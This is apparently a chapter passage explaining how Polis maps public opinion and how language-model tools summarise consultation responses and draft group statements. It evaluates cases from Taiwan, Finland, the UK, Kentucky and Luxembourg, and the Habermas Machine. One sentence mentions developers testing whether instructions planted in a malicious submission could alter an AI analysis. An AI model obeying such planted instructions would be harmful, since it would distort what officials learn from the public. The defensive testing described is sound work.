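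Collective decisions often fail to meet these conditions. The error model needs some drafts to be wrong, and Article 14's second reviewer is useful because a face either matches or does not. Suppose an AI drafts a school policy that bans chatbots from all homework. If the draft gets the date of a new exam rule wrong, the head can correct it. But a student and a teacher may disagree about whether the ban itself is a mistake, and then *e* has no agreed value. If the head softens the ban, the head is making a choice on behalf of everyone else rather than correcting an error. A second reviewer would only add another preference. The head can still check the draft's facts, but the school will have to settle the ban some other way.

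## Mapping the opinions of a large public

Before a school settles a dispute like the one over banning chatbots, it can find out who disagrees with whom and about what. Twenty-four people in a school hall can do this by talking, but several thousand residents are too many for that, and an online comment thread tends to favour whoever posts most. Polis, the open-source tool that Taiwan used for its consultation on Uber, has people vote on one another's statements instead of replying to them.

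A convener poses a question and writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add short statements for others to vote on. The software uses only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it works equally well in any language. A person or a language model has to write any summary in words.

### From votes to a map

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the platform's developers, describes the method. The votes form a matrix with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement and normally leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

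With 100 statements, each participant has 100 numbers, too many to picture. Principal component analysis reduces them to two. It treats each participant as a point and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. If people who agree that Uber's drivers are safer nearly always disagree that Uber competes unfairly, the two statements measure much the same thing, and the analysis merges them into one axis. The result is a map on which people who voted alike are close together. The software doesn't label the axes, so somebody has to work out from the statements what each one means.

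Filling in missing votes with averages makes people who voted on few statements look more average than they are, so they bunch up in the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues admit that this correction is somewhat ad hoc.

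Next, Polis sorts the points into opinion groups using a clustering method called k-means. The method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates the groups most clearly. For each group, it lists the statements on which the members voted most differently from everyone else.

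### Scoring support across groups

If Polis ranked statements by total support, a large group could win every time. It therefore also ranks them by a score that depends on support in every group:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1)/(votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator sets the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, and keeps one or two votes from looking like unanimity. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the same formula in *Group Informed Consensus*, part of its documentation, and explains that the formula is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

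Suppose that Polis has found one group of 50 people and another of 10, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 50 | Agree in group of 10 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 40 | 5 | 75% | 41/52 × 6/12 = 0.39 |
| Second statement | 30 | 8 | 63% | 31/52 × 9/12 = 0.45 |

The second statement ranks higher although seven fewer people support it, because the ten people in the small group count for as much as the fifty in the large one. If all fifty supported a statement and all ten opposed it, it would score only 0.08. Giving a small group something close to a veto is a political choice, not a statistical one. It seems fair if the ten are taxi drivers whose living is at stake, but it is harder to defend if they just happened to click in a similar way.

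The score also depends on how the software groups people. Suppose it had divided the same 60 people into two groups of 30, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them. The first statement would then score 0.54 and the second 0.39, so the ranking would reverse without anyone changing a vote. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

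### Uber in Taiwan

Polis became famous through Taiwan. In a talk at MIT, Tang (2026) recalled that civic technologists were already using it in 2014, when the Sunflower Movement occupied parliament. Members of the same community then set up vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on new rules, including rules for Uber in 2015.

The facilitators invited taxi and Uber drivers and paid for Facebook posts to reach a wider public. Close to 2,000 people participated, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The facilitators removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated statements, and Polis dropped people with fewer than seven votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

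The participants split into two groups, for and against Uber. The first axis of the map separated these groups and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. But both groups agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance, that regulation should be fair, and that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve taxis. Agreement depended heavily on how statements were worded. Opponents of Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve.

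The vTaiwan process continued with face-to-face discussion before any law was made. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, say Polis informed Taiwan's national ridesharing policy, which seems right. How much difference Polis made is less clear, since no similar consultation ran without it and officials might have thought of insurance anyway. The map also left out about 72% of the variation in the votes, so "two groups" was a simplification even here.

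More recent vTaiwan exercises can be much smaller. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes one in which 104 people voted on Polis in December 2024. Three days after the online count, 44 self-selected participants attended a workshop in Taipei.

### Finland's national discussions

Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, brought Polis to the country in 2023 with a four-week discussion of Finland's future. Sitra's *What do you think about AI, Finland?* reports that 18,000 people took part and that Polis found two groups, named reformers and preservers. They differed most over freedom of speech, racism, gender and drug policy, but both groups agreed on up to 40% of the statements. Saloranta's *Mistä olikaan kyse asukasosallisuuden kokeiluissa* (2024) lists at least seven of Finland's wellbeing services counties, which run health and social care, that have also tried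 the tool. Sitra now uses an adapted version of Polis called Voxit.

In September 2025 Sitra and the consultancy Reaktor asked the public about AI in public services. According to Sitra's *Summary*, 6,429 participants cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements. The average was about 55 votes per person, but only about half voted more than 20 times, and more than 1,000 voted only once. The software placed 3,799 people in an "AI-cautious" group and 868 in an "AI-positive" one. The remaining 27.4% had voted too few times to be placed in either.

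The most popular statement, with 97% agreement, was that under-18s should also learn to search for information without AI. The sharpest disagreements were about health. For example, 63% of the AI-positive group wanted a personal AI doctor on their phone, compared with 9% of the AI-cautious group.

Sitra's figures for each group show that the cross-group score can rank a statement below a less popular one. One statement would bar AI from decisions affecting a person's livelihood, legal protection or health. Another calls for support for Finnish and European AI development. Across the two groups, about 77% of voters agreed with the first and 73% with the second. But only 45% of the AI-positive group agreed with the first, so its cross-group score is about 0.41, compared with about 0.59 for the second. A ministry that read only the cross-group ranking might overlook a protection that most participants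 wanted.

A data analyst who regrouped the same participants found three groups: optimists (38%), critical adopters (24%) and sceptics (38%). The optimists' share is about twice that of the software's AI-positive group, so the difference can't be fully explained by the cautious group splitting in two, as Sitra describes it. The software's grouping makes the public look cautious with a few enthusiasts, while the analyst's makes it look like two equal camps with some people in between. Sitra sensibly advises caution about the sizes of the analyst's groups, and the same caution should apply to the software's.

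Sitra and Reaktor turned the results into a rulebook for AI in public services. Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent* includes a sample instruction for an AI system to reflect the views of "the majority of Finns". The discussion can't show what most Finns think, because anyone could join, not only the 10,000 randomly selected people Sitra invited by post. Sitra had not aimed for a perfectly representative group, and people with higher education were common in both opinion groups.

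### A small exercise in Oxford

An exercise at the Civic AI Conference in Oxford in March 2026 involved far fewer people. *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, a web page rebuilt from the exported votes, reports 62 participants and 671 votes on 20 statements. Three groups had 21, 17 and 7 members, and the other 17 participants were in none of them.

Three statements concerned schools. The one with the highest support of any statement was that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, with which 94% of 31 voters agreed. Of 35 voters, 86% agreed that communities should have a voice in how local schools and hospitals use AI. But only 24% of 34 voters agreed that AI tools in schools do more to help struggling students catch up than to harm learning, while 47% disagreed and the rest passed.

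The ranking may not be the most useful result for a school writing its AI policy. A school could teach children to question AI and either ban chatbots from homework or require them. The statement with the lowest support is much closer to what the school has to decide, and the responses to it show that people are divided and many are unsure.

The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports the same exercise with 61 participants and 551 votes. The overall percentages are close to those on the other page, but the groups are very different. For example, the statement that families caring for someone seriously ill should be offered AI tools, even imperfect ones, had 49% overall support in one report and 51% in the other. Yet support in the smallest group was 100% on the other page and 0% in the conference report, where that group was eight people labelled "Principled Sceptics".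 Renaming the groups wouldn't reconcile the two reports, because the conference report has two groups at 15% or below and the other page has none below 38%.

Groups this small probably shouldn't have names. On the rebuilt page, 17 of the 45 people placed in groups had cast fewer than seven votes, and six had cast only one. Polis relaxes its seven-vote minimum for very small conversations, where a few votes can move a whole group.

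### Missing votes and unstable groups

Larger conversations have related problems. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them and got the same number as Polis in only 70. One reason is that Polis updates its groups continuously, starting from the previous ones, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Neither number is necessarily better. But Polis never chooses fewer than two groups, so a public with no real division would still appear divided. It reported exactly two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations.

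*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that a person can end up far from the centre of the group meant to represent them, and that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data.

Blair and colleagues tested how missing votes affect the cross-group score. They took French election surveys in which voters had approved or disapproved every candidate, hid some of the votes, and compared the new rankings with the original ones. The Polis rankings became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half the votes were visible. When they also imitated the way Polis chooses what to show people, the rankings at low visibility tended to run opposite to the original ones. In the median Polis conversation they looked up, participants had cast 15.5% of the possible votes.

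This test was probably harsher than a real conversation. The surveys covered only 12 and 16 candidates, so at 15.5% a voter would have judged about two of them. Participants in Gelauff's conversations typically voted on around 30 statements, which gives far more information about their views. A more worrying result is that, even with no votes missing, the Polis score ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12 candidates in the 2007 survey, although 47% of voters approved of him and both of the researchers' alternative scores put him first.

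Those alternatives don't rely on a single set of groups. One of them, pairwise disagreement, adds up how often each pair of people who approve a statement disagree about other statements. A statement scores well if many pairs who usually disagree both approve it. This is close to what most people mean by common ground, and the method was much more robust to missing votes.

### Which statements people see

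Most participants leave before they have seen everything. In conversations with long lists of statements, Gelauff estimates that the median participant voted on 15% of those available, so the order matters. Polis chooses the next statement at random, but gives some statements better odds:

priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of responses so far, and *a* and *p* are the estimated shares of agree votes and passes. *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last term is 9 for a new statement and falls to 3 after ten responses, which gives new statements a chance to be seen.

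The formula favours agreement. If ten people have all agreed with one statement and ten have all disagreed with another, the first gets 121 times the priority of the second when *E* is equal. A few early passes can also make a statement unlikely to appear for a long time. Such weighting is defensible in a tool for finding common ground, but an unpopular idea may never reach the people who would have liked it. Gelauff also discovered that a bug had switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, a period that includes the Oxford exercise, making every statement equally likely to appear. Conveners could easily have missed the change because the screen looked the same.

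### Who turns up and what they agree on

People choose whether to join a Polis conversation, whereas organisers select the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery. Attendees at a conference on civic AI, for example, have unusual views on the subject. Adding more volunteers doesn't make the sample representative, because 18,000 people who like online consultations still differ from the people who don't. Participation is also often anonymous, and someone who clears their browser's cookies can be counted twice.

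How serious this is depends on what Polis is used for. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have asked whether Polis surveys a population or builds consensus, and that participants may see results while they are still voting. Self-selection and visible results are serious flaws in a survey, but they matter less if the aim is to find proposals that a later meeting can examine. The second use has much better support, and percentages from Polis should rarely be used to describe what a whole country thinks.

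A statement may also win broad agreement because it is a platitude. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Almost everyone favours safety and fairness, so a score that rewards agreement in every group will push statements endorsing them to the top. Blair and colleagues suggest having people or a language model rate how substantial each statement is, so that platitudes count for less. That might help, but it would give the rater a good deal of influence over the result.

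A simpler check is to ask whether anyone would have to act differently if the statement became policy. "Safety is important" fails this check, but a requirement to carry liability insurance passes because someone would have to buy the insurance.

### Who is in charge

The convener chooses the question and writes the opening statements, known as seeds. The median in Gelauff's conversations was 23 seeds. Participants can add statements and topics under the main theme, so they still have much more power over the agenda than in an ordinary survey, as Kirsi Hantula of Sitra argues in Interoperable Europe's *Voxit polling platform launches European collaboration*. But the convener sets the theme and decides what to publish. Finns proposed more than 560 statements in 2025, and Sitra accepted 171. Many of the rejected statements repeated earlier ones, and others concerned AI's effects on society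 and democracy, which participants wanted to discuss more than the organisers did.

Conveners could use this power to remove opinions they dislike. Gelauff found little sign of this. Rejected statements drew more passes than comparable statements but not clearly more disagreement, which suggests they were mostly confusing or off topic. However, the comparison covers only statements that had received at least ten votes from others before removal, so it excludes any opinion that a moderator blocked at once.

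Participants in Oxford could also submit statements, but the exported data marks only one account as an author, so all 20 statements seem to have come from the organisers. That makes the exercise closer to an ordinary opinion poll.

Polis's advocates count it as AI because the software finds patterns in the votes that nobody has labelled in advance, which is a basic form of machine learning. Its methods may seem too simple for the label, since principal component analysis dates from 1901 and k-means from 1967. Advocates also regard Polis as AI-in-the-loop, because people write the statements, vote on them and interpret the groups. Tang describes this role for AI as "on tap, not on top". The results usually go to a discussion among citizens, stakeholders or decision-makers, according to the Computational Democracy Project. Without the software, a town could still count the votes and hold its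 meeting, but it would have no map of opinions.

The description fits vTaiwan, where people met to discuss the results. It would fit less well if a ministry made the five highest-scoring statements policy, because the software would then have selected the options and officials would only have approved them. *Computing Consensus* (2026), an article about the makers of Polis, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. The cross-group score reflects the idea that a proposal is better when it offends no group. Many people would accept this for taxi rules but not for civil rights, where a minority may need something that a large group opposes.

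Even a good map of public opinion may have no effect. Tang says a convener should promise in advance to act on the results, because otherwise they become "a beautiful report that goes unread". For Finland's first national discussion, Sitra promised in *What do you think Finland?* (2023) to summarise the results and forward the comments to the relevant ministries.

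## Summarising public submissions with people checking

Summarising thousands of comments, as Sitra promised to do, is laborious. Polis only has to count votes, but most public consultations ask people to answer in their own words, and somebody has to turn the answers into a report. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Large language models can now do most of the sorting in hours. They usually work in a human-in-the-loop design, in which officials check the analysis before ministers or councillors decide what to do.

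### From comments to a report

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the method in detail. The department built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, and has used it on 200,000 responses.

CAT first uses a language model to propose themes, giving it the background to the consultation, the question and the responses in batches. CAT repeats this several times with the responses in a different random order, since their position can affect which themes the model finds, and then merges the overlapping themes into one list. Officials compare the list with a random sample of responses and can reword, merge, split, delete or add themes.

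Next, several model runs assign the approved themes to every response, and a theme is kept for a response only if most runs agree on it. The software then counts how many responses mention each theme. Officials write the report and choose quotations, though in some other tools the model drafts this part too. A good report links each claim to the responses behind it.

| Step | What a person can check | What the check can miss |
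|---|---|---|
| Proposing themes | Whether a random sample of responses contains points missing from the list | Points too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Assigning themes | Whether a person who codes some responses afresh chooses the same themes | A theme that is correct but too broad |
| Counting | Whether the totals match the assignments | Whether the people who responded resemble the public |
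| Writing | Whether each quotation and claim matches the original responses | Points that dropped out at an earlier step |

Quotations are the easiest to check, because a search for the exact words will find an invented one, and omissions are the hardest.

### Consult and its scores

Consult is part of Humphrey, a set of AI tools that the UK government built for its officials. In 2025 officials used it to sort more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water sector, into themes. According to *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025), this took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have checked most of the assignments one by one.

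A much larger check followed when the Department for Work and Pensions consulted the public on disability benefits and employment support. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government unit that makes Consult, describes how 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. They saw each response with the themes Consult had assigned to it, and ticked or unticked themes where they disagreed. Two reviewers independently judged each of the first 17,000 responses, and one reviewer judged each of the rest.

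The evaluation measures agreement with a score called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

If a reviewer thinks a response mentions themes A and C but Consult assigned only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The overall score is the average over all responses. The government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the scores for two earlier consultations.

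| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the benefits consultation, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical themes for only 65%. In a ranking of themes by frequency, the reviewers' changes moved a theme by half a place on average. Scores were almost the same for people with and without a disability. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's theme assignments are at least as good as those of a human process.

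### What agreement with human coders shows

The scores show that Consult usually assigns themes that a reviewer finds acceptable. But the reviewers started from Consult's answers, so the scores don't show that its answers match people's answers more closely than people's answers match each other.

Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, then one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult's F1 against each reviewer is 0.8, while the reviewers' F1 against each other is only 0.67. Consult therefore appears to agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other, even though both thought it had missed a theme. This pattern is realistic because reviewers in the benefits consultation added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. Policy experts also gave feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the 0.816 and 0.710 figures may be based on different theme lists.

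Replies from a campaign website give a reason for caution. When two reviewers judged each reply, Consult's agreement scores with them were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the later phase, with one reviewer for each reply, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging. The rise might reflect a better list of themes, but it could also mean that the later reviewers accepted more of what they saw. The median check in the main consultation took 19 seconds, though reviewers spent longer on long responses, so they weren't simply clicking through.

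A blind test, in which people code the responses without seeing the software's answers, avoids this problem. The Department for Transport ran both blind and non-blind tests. CAT's F1 for assigning themes was 0.75 when people coded blind and 0.93 when they corrected CAT's own assignments. CAT found 75% of the themes that people had listed independently, but 90% of those on lists that officials had made by editing CAT's. The blind and non-blind tests used largely different sets of responses, and the department credits better models with some of the later gains, so automation bias probably explains only part of the gap. The blind figures are still the ones to use for judging how well the software would do without a reviewer.

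Even in a blind comparison, the result depends on which people CAT is compared with. CAT generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but most of those people were online workers. On one question, two of the department's own researchers had coded the same 50 responses. They agreed with each other more than CAT agreed with a researcher, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.77 compared with 0.60. The sample is small, but this is the only blind comparison with professional coders.

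Raw agreement percentages can mislead too. CAT and the blind coders agreed on 93% of decisions about whether a response contained a theme. But if a list has 20 themes and a typical response mentions two, software that assigned no themes would still agree with the coders on 90% of decisions.

The department also stresses that experts legitimately disagree about what a text means, which makes a perfect score practically impossible. One careful reader may divide a set of responses into "cost" and "fairness", while another puts them all under "cost to poorer families". A score based on how closely their lists match can't show which list gives a minister the better picture.

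### How a rare objection disappears

Suppose a council receives 5,000 responses to a plan to close a street to cars. Three come from wheelchair users who point out that the pedestrian diversion ends in a flight of steps. The model puts these under "accessibility", together with 400 comments about parking and bus stops. The label is correct, so a reviewer would approve it. The councillors then read in the report that many residents raised accessibility, but they never learn about the steps.

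The usual scores would barely change if the model made a mistake here. If it assigned completely wrong themes to all three responses, the average F1 would fall by at most 0.0006.

Reading a sample would probably not help either. The Department for Transport built a calculator to estimate how many responses officials should read. It assumes that every main theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and for 5,000 responses and 15 themes it gives a starting sample of 120. A sample of that size has a 99.8% chance of including a theme found in 5% of responses, but only about a 7% chance of including any of the three comments about the steps. People who analyse consultations by hand also tend to build their list of themes from a sample, often of 100 to 200 responses, but if they then read all the rest to assign the themes, one of them may notice the comments about the steps.

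The benefits evaluation has the same weakness. Its ranking test reasonably left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes can move a rare theme far up or down the ranking. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses as making a substantive point that was not on the list of themes. The Incubator for AI takes this low share as reassurance that no common theme was missing, and it probably is. But 4.5% amounts to about 3,200 responses, and a problem that affects only a few claimants can still be a good reason to change a rule.

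CAT tries to deal with this by separately listing "golden insights", points that only a few people raised but that may matter for policy. Officials approved 749 of these in the live pilots, along with 480 main themes. The list is a sensible addition, but someone still has to judge which rare points matter, and some users were unsure what counted as a golden insight. CAT can also flag responses that contain concrete proposals, technical expertise or the perspectives of disabled people. Reading every flagged response would give the wheelchair users a much better chance of being noticed than reading another hundred responses at random.

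Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The department found no systematic difference in CAT's accuracy between demographic groups, but it tested only three questions and recruited the respondents online. Only 11 respondents were 70 or older and only seven had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse. The test also covered only the assignment of themes, so it can't show whether some people's concerns were less likely to become themes.

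### Bowling Green and Cambridge

In most consultations, the count for a theme shows how many people raised it, not how many agree with it. An online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, held from 14 February to 17 March 2025, measured agreement directly by having residents vote on one another's ideas in Polis. Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped to run it, reports in *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* that nearly 8,000 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and over a million votes.

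Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, then grouped the ideas, measured the agreement on each and produced a public web report. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* says this took minutes instead of the days or weeks a team would have needed by hand. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that it saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. Both figures come from the vendor, and neither measures whether the report was accurate. The conversation was open to all of Warren County, which has about 150,000 people, so turnout was closer to one in twenty than the one in ten that Google reports for Bowling Green.

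Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how, after the report, eight volunteer groups on subjects such as housing and public health reviewed the residents' ideas together and combined them with their own. InnoEngine, a local consultancy, then merged the groups' recommendations into nine priorities with guidance from a steering committee. People could therefore reconsider what Sensemaker had produced, instead of just approving it. But these people were mostly community leaders, not a cross-section of the residents who had voted.

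The county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback (*What Could BG Be?*). The 2026 plan includes investment in the riverfront, but it is hard to tell whether this was because of the votes, since the groups had ideas of their own and riverfronts are also popular with planners.

A national follow-up, We the People, tried to avoid self-selection. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that it involved around 2,500 Americans, five from every congressional district, with the overall sample balanced by age, race, party and education.

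Cambridge, in England, used AI for a smaller job. In 2024 the city asked residents about design guidelines for its northern neighbourhoods, through surveys and comments on a map. It drafted five design principles from the replies and then asked for more feedback. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) reports that an AI tool called Insights roughly halved the time needed to process the written input. That figure doesn't cover the rest of the consultation or measure the quality of the work. But residents could object in the second round if the principles misrepresented their views, which few consultations allow.

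### Officials checking and participants correcting

Officials can check a summary against the submissions, but only the people who wrote them can tell whether it reflects what they meant. Officials may also have an interest in the result. CAT's reviewers may work for the department whose policy the public is criticising, and they can remove themes they consider unimportant for policy. Even in good faith, an official who has spent a year on a proposal may find some objections irrelevant.

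A citizens' assembly ran in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, between March and June 2026. The city invited 10,000 residents at random, 551 registered, and the organisers selected about 40 of them to reflect the population. The members discussed how public spaces could strengthen community life. According to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), people in the room spoke seven languages.

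*Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) describes how members checked software-generated summaries of their own discussions. A phone on each table ran Dembrane, software that transcribed the conversation without identifying the speakers, and members could pause the recording. After the discussion, they and their facilitator reviewed the software's analysis together and corrected anything it had misrepresented. Dembrane could then translate the corrected version for the other tables. One facilitator who spoke no French used these translations to follow the French-speaking groups.

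The facilitators say in *Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) that they reviewed all the AI output, including drafting help from Anthropic's Claude, and that the members' own worksheets, cards and presentations remained the main source for the recommendations. Before the final vote, members revised the draft recommendations, and anyone with a serious objection could withhold consent. A mistake in a summary would therefore have reached the city only if the people at the table, the facilitators and then the members again had all missed it.

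This is an AI-in-the-loop design, because the members could have carried on with paper and interpreters. Checking is more meaningful here than in a large consultation, since the people at the table remember what they said ten minutes earlier. Participants can still make a summary worse, for example when a confident member edits out someone else's doubts. Esch shows that the arrangement is workable, though the evidence comes from organisations that helped to run the assembly. Nobody has published a count of the errors that members corrected, so we can't tell from Esch how accurate the arrangement is.

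### Who should group the ideas

Some facilitators object even to accurate AI summaries. They see grouping ideas as a large part of what a group meets to do. When members argue over whether "more benches" belongs with "safety" or with "places for old people", they find out what the others want benches for. A facilitator quoted by Chwalisz and colleagues calls this clustering "the heart of the process". Other facilitators have noticed participants lose energy when software takes over the work. Zakia Elvang, of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, warns of a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and their own results.

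Chwalisz and colleagues largely accept the objection. They consider it harmful to give transcripts to a model and present the result to the group as "what you said". But they support first drafts that a group can question and revise, especially in large or multilingual meetings, and give Esch as an example. One of them co-founded Dembrane, so they have a stake in that conclusion, though they are open about what such tools can damage.

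The case for machine summaries is strongest when the participants would not have met anyway. The Department for Transport acknowledges that human analysts sometimes study only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation. Responses outside the sample then have no effect on the analysis. CAT processes every response, and the department estimates that it saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, compared with having people analyse every response. Bertelsmann Stiftung argues that these tools let governments handle large volumes of comments while keeping most of their quality. Analysing submissions was the most common use of AI in the 50 cases it studied, with 15 cases.

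These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different settings. Forty people in a room can group their own ideas, and if software does it for them, they lose the discussion. Fifty thousand people who each filled in a form would not have had that discussion anyway. Their risk is that officials will treat processing as equivalent to reading, since software can assign a theme to every response without any person seeing most of them. Officials could reasonably spend some of the hours saved on reading unusual submissions in full.

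Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, goes further and argues that generative AI should stay out of decision-making. Parent's reasons are that nobody can inspect how a model reached its answer, and that the explanations it generates when asked are only plausible accounts composed afterwards. Parent also rejects human vetting as a remedy, because checking takes as much effort as doing the research, models produce text too fast to check thoroughly, and the checker takes the blame, as Green also warned. Parent does accept AI in public deliberation if participants understand its strengths and limits, but sees danger in models making decisions or advising decision-makers out of public view.

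A consultation summary that only a minister's staff can examine comes close to that danger. CAT's developers found some support for the point about opacity. They had hoped to use the model's internal probabilities to flag doubtful assignments, but the probabilities indicated near-certainty every time, even when reviewers thought the assignment was wrong. They are also testing whether instructions in a malicious submission could change the analysis.

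Parent's claim about effort is right for omissions but too strong for assigning themes, because a person can check a short response in seconds. A complete ban would also leave large consultations with too few readers, as before. Parent's alternative is a map of questions, proposals and arguments that anyone can inspect, with AI helping people contribute to it. A department could move towards this by publishing the anonymised responses with the theme list and the assignments. A wheelchair user who had written about the steps could then look up how the comment had been assigned and complain if the specific point had been lost under "accessibility".

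## Drafting statements for a group to accept or reject

Most collective decisions end in a text that the group has to agree on, such as a policy, a recommendation or a joint statement. Writing one is slow because a change that satisfies one member may lead another to object. A language model can produce a new draft in seconds, so several projects have had a model write the drafts and the group judge them.

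The best-known system for drafting such statements is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested on British volunteers in 2023. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for groups of about five people. Unlike a facilitator in a live chat, the AI communicates with each member privately, and the members never talk to one another. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

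1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model turns the opinions into 16 candidate statements, each meant to express common ground.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 statements.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the drafting and the simulated vote to produce several winners.
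5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises the chosen statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on how earlier participants had ranked statements. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a January 2026 review of the project, Tessler, Evans and colleagues credit the simulated vote more than the drafting for the statements' popularity.

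### Three people and three drafts

Suppose a student, a teacher and a parent have each written an opinion about chatbots and homework. The drafting model produces three statements. One bans chatbots, one allows them if students disclose their use, and one lets each teacher decide. The second model predicts these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Disclose | Teacher decides | Ban |
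| Teacher | Teacher decides | Disclose | Ban |
| Parent | Ban | Teacher decides | Disclose |

Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. "Teacher decides" wins because it beats each of the other drafts by two to one. The teacher and the parent prefer it to "disclose", and the student and the teacher prefer it to "ban".

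Sometimes the comparisons form a cycle, so that every draft loses to another. The Schulze method handles this by comparing chains of victories, with the strength of each chain measured by its narrowest victory. It also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the drafts.

The result depends on accurate predictions. Suppose the parent's opinion was badly worded, and the model predicts that the parent would put "disclose" second and "teacher decides" third. "Disclose" would then beat both other drafts by two to one, so the machine would pick the draft the parent likes least. The real vote that follows can correct this mistake only if participants also see a better draft.

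The 2026 review acknowledges this problem. A model may predict votes less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, and so misrepresent them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted votes so that they can correct them, which seems like the minimum a group should require.

### What the 2024 study found

The study involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

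The mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were about 20% longer than theirs, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

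The 56% figure is out of date, because both models were versions of Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, and current models write much better. But size was not the only factor even then, since the specially trained models did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions.

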